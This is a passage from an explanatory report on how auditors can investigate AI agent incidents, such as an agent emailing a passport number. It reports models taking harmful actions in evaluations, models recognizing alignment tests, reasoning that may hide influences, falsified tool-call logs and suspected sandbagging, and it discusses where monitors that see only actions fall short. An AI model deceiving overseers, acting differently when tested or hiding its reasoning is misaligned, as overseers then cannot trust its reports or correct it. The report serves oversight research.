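| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
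| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score when judged only by their actions. Their reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go ahead if attacking were easier. A log of actions would give some hint of this if the model had tried and failed, but not if it anticipated the obstacle and never tried.

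The traces also affect how much weight the scores deserve. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% may be weak evidence of what it would do with real targets. Opus 5.5 has the opposite problem, because newer Anthropic models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers can't tell whether those models behave better or just recognize the test. An auditor without the traces would have missed both problems and read the percentages as a ranking.

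Other comparisons of monitors support this. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading the reasoning helped when an agent mentioned a side task in it but left no evidence of the task in its tool calls, as in the chess example. The paper's main monitor reads only actions, however, so that it works even when the reasoning is missing or unreliable.

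*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small looped models. Monitors that saw only the actions did much worse than those that read the reasoning, and on some tasks the gap grew with more loops. In several examples where a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer, the reasoning still mentioned the hint, but the answer got shorter and stopped mentioning it. The examples are hand-picked, and the researchers don't treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

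How much an investigator loses when reasoning is hidden depends on the conduct. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the institute based on interviews with 25 experts, describes monitoring of actions as a minimum level of oversight. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as emailing a passport number to a stranger, but works badly when the same action could be innocent, such as recommending a hotel or getting a chemistry question wrong. In those cases, reasoning in readable text is currently the most informative evidence, but the report identifies more than 20 ways that this and other means of oversight could weaken as models develop.

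Access to traces is therefore less useful if the traces get worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how much better their monitors perform with the reasoning than with actions alone. If the difference shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or methods that read actions have improved. An outside auditor could use the published figure to estimate how much the hidden trace would add before negotiating for access.

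### Records worth requesting

An auditor investigating the passport email could ask the provider for these:

| Record or permission | What it would help settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace, under confidentiality | Whether the model wrote about the planted passage or the recipient | Whether that writing gives the real cause |
| Signed, timed logs | The order of events, and whether anyone changed the entries later | Whether the entries were true when signed |
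| Exact model version | Whether reruns use the model that sent the email | Why it did so |
| Sampling settings and hidden instructions | Whether reruns match the original conditions, and whether the provider's own text played a part | Which trace the model drew |
| Re-execution by a trusted party | Whether this model could plausibly have written this trace, and how likely the email was at each point | What the model was trying to do |
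| Permission to fine-tune | Whether the model has an ability it didn't show | Whether it held back deliberately |

The model version, sampling settings and hidden instructions are the easiest records to start with, because they are only a few lines of text and could rule out whole explanations. Sampling settings matter because a model that sends the email once in 100 runs at one temperature might send it more or less often at another. If the provider's hidden instructions required the agent to copy bookings to a partner company, that could be enough to end the investigation.

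Signed logs help only if the agent can't interfere with what goes into them. A signature on one of the altered tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts would have proved that nobody changed the entry after it was signed, but the entry was already false. The program that writes and signs the log should therefore run on a separate system from the agent, ideally the one that receives the call.

Re-execution allows a more precise experiment than an outsider can run, and could also confirm the token count. A customer's reruns have to start from the prompt, but someone with the weights and the original trace can start just before the email, with all the earlier reasoning in place, and count how often the model sends it. They can then cut the planted passage and any reasoning about it, and count again. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar, but worked from an edited summary. Re-execution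 depends on the provider keeping the model usable. OpenAI's prototype was locked away within weeks, so even investigators working on site couldn't rerun it.

Fine-tuning matters mainly for suspected sandbagging and would contribute little to the investigation of an email.

### What providers object to

Providers object to releasing reasoning traces mainly because competitors could use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. This objection has some force for a large audit but very little for a single incident, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from the trace of one hotel booking. A confidentiality agreement can also forbid using the trace for training.

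Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the traces that researchers decoded in August 2026 contained passwords. If the trace comes from the customer's own session, most of the private information in it should already be the customer's. The provider can check for any other private information and delete it before handing over the trace, but should mark each deletion so the auditor knows something is missing.

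Security is the strongest objection in cases like these two, because a trace from a successful attack may contain instructions for repeating it. Traces can also reveal how the provider's monitors work. Neither concern applies to most business incidents.

Investigators in both cases found ways around these problems. METR's team read unredacted traces on OpenAI's premises. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also published a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In the other investigation, Anthropic and the institute agreed that a few researchers at each could analyze the full transcripts while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive parts.

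A provider that refuses even this could answer written questions about the trace. The auditor might ask whether the trace mentions the recipient's address and where that address first appears. A neutral third party could read the trace and sign the answers. The auditor would learn much less from these answers than from the trace itself, because the most important passage may be one nobody thought to ask about.

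When investigators need a company's agreement to get access, that affects what they publish. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticizes OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding extremely restrictive terms. The reader wants investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wants legislation to require it after serious incidents if companies don't offer it.

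### What auditors are entitled to

An ordinary customer has no general right to any of the records in the table above. The customer gets what the API returns and what the contract adds, so the time to ask for logs, a fixed model version and help with investigations is before signing. METR and the institute got far more through agreements with the companies. METR has called for AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

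The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further for the most capable models. It asks companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test these models, with some exceptions, and to give enough evaluators free access, including to reasoning traces where available. Signing is voluntary and the purpose is to assess large-scale risks, so the code doesn't give a travel company with one leaked passport number a right to see a trace.

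Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. This puts into practice the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Hiring an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may read. For the suspicions discussed here, the most important terms are whether the auditor can see raw traces, choose which ones to read, and publish a conclusion the company dislikes.
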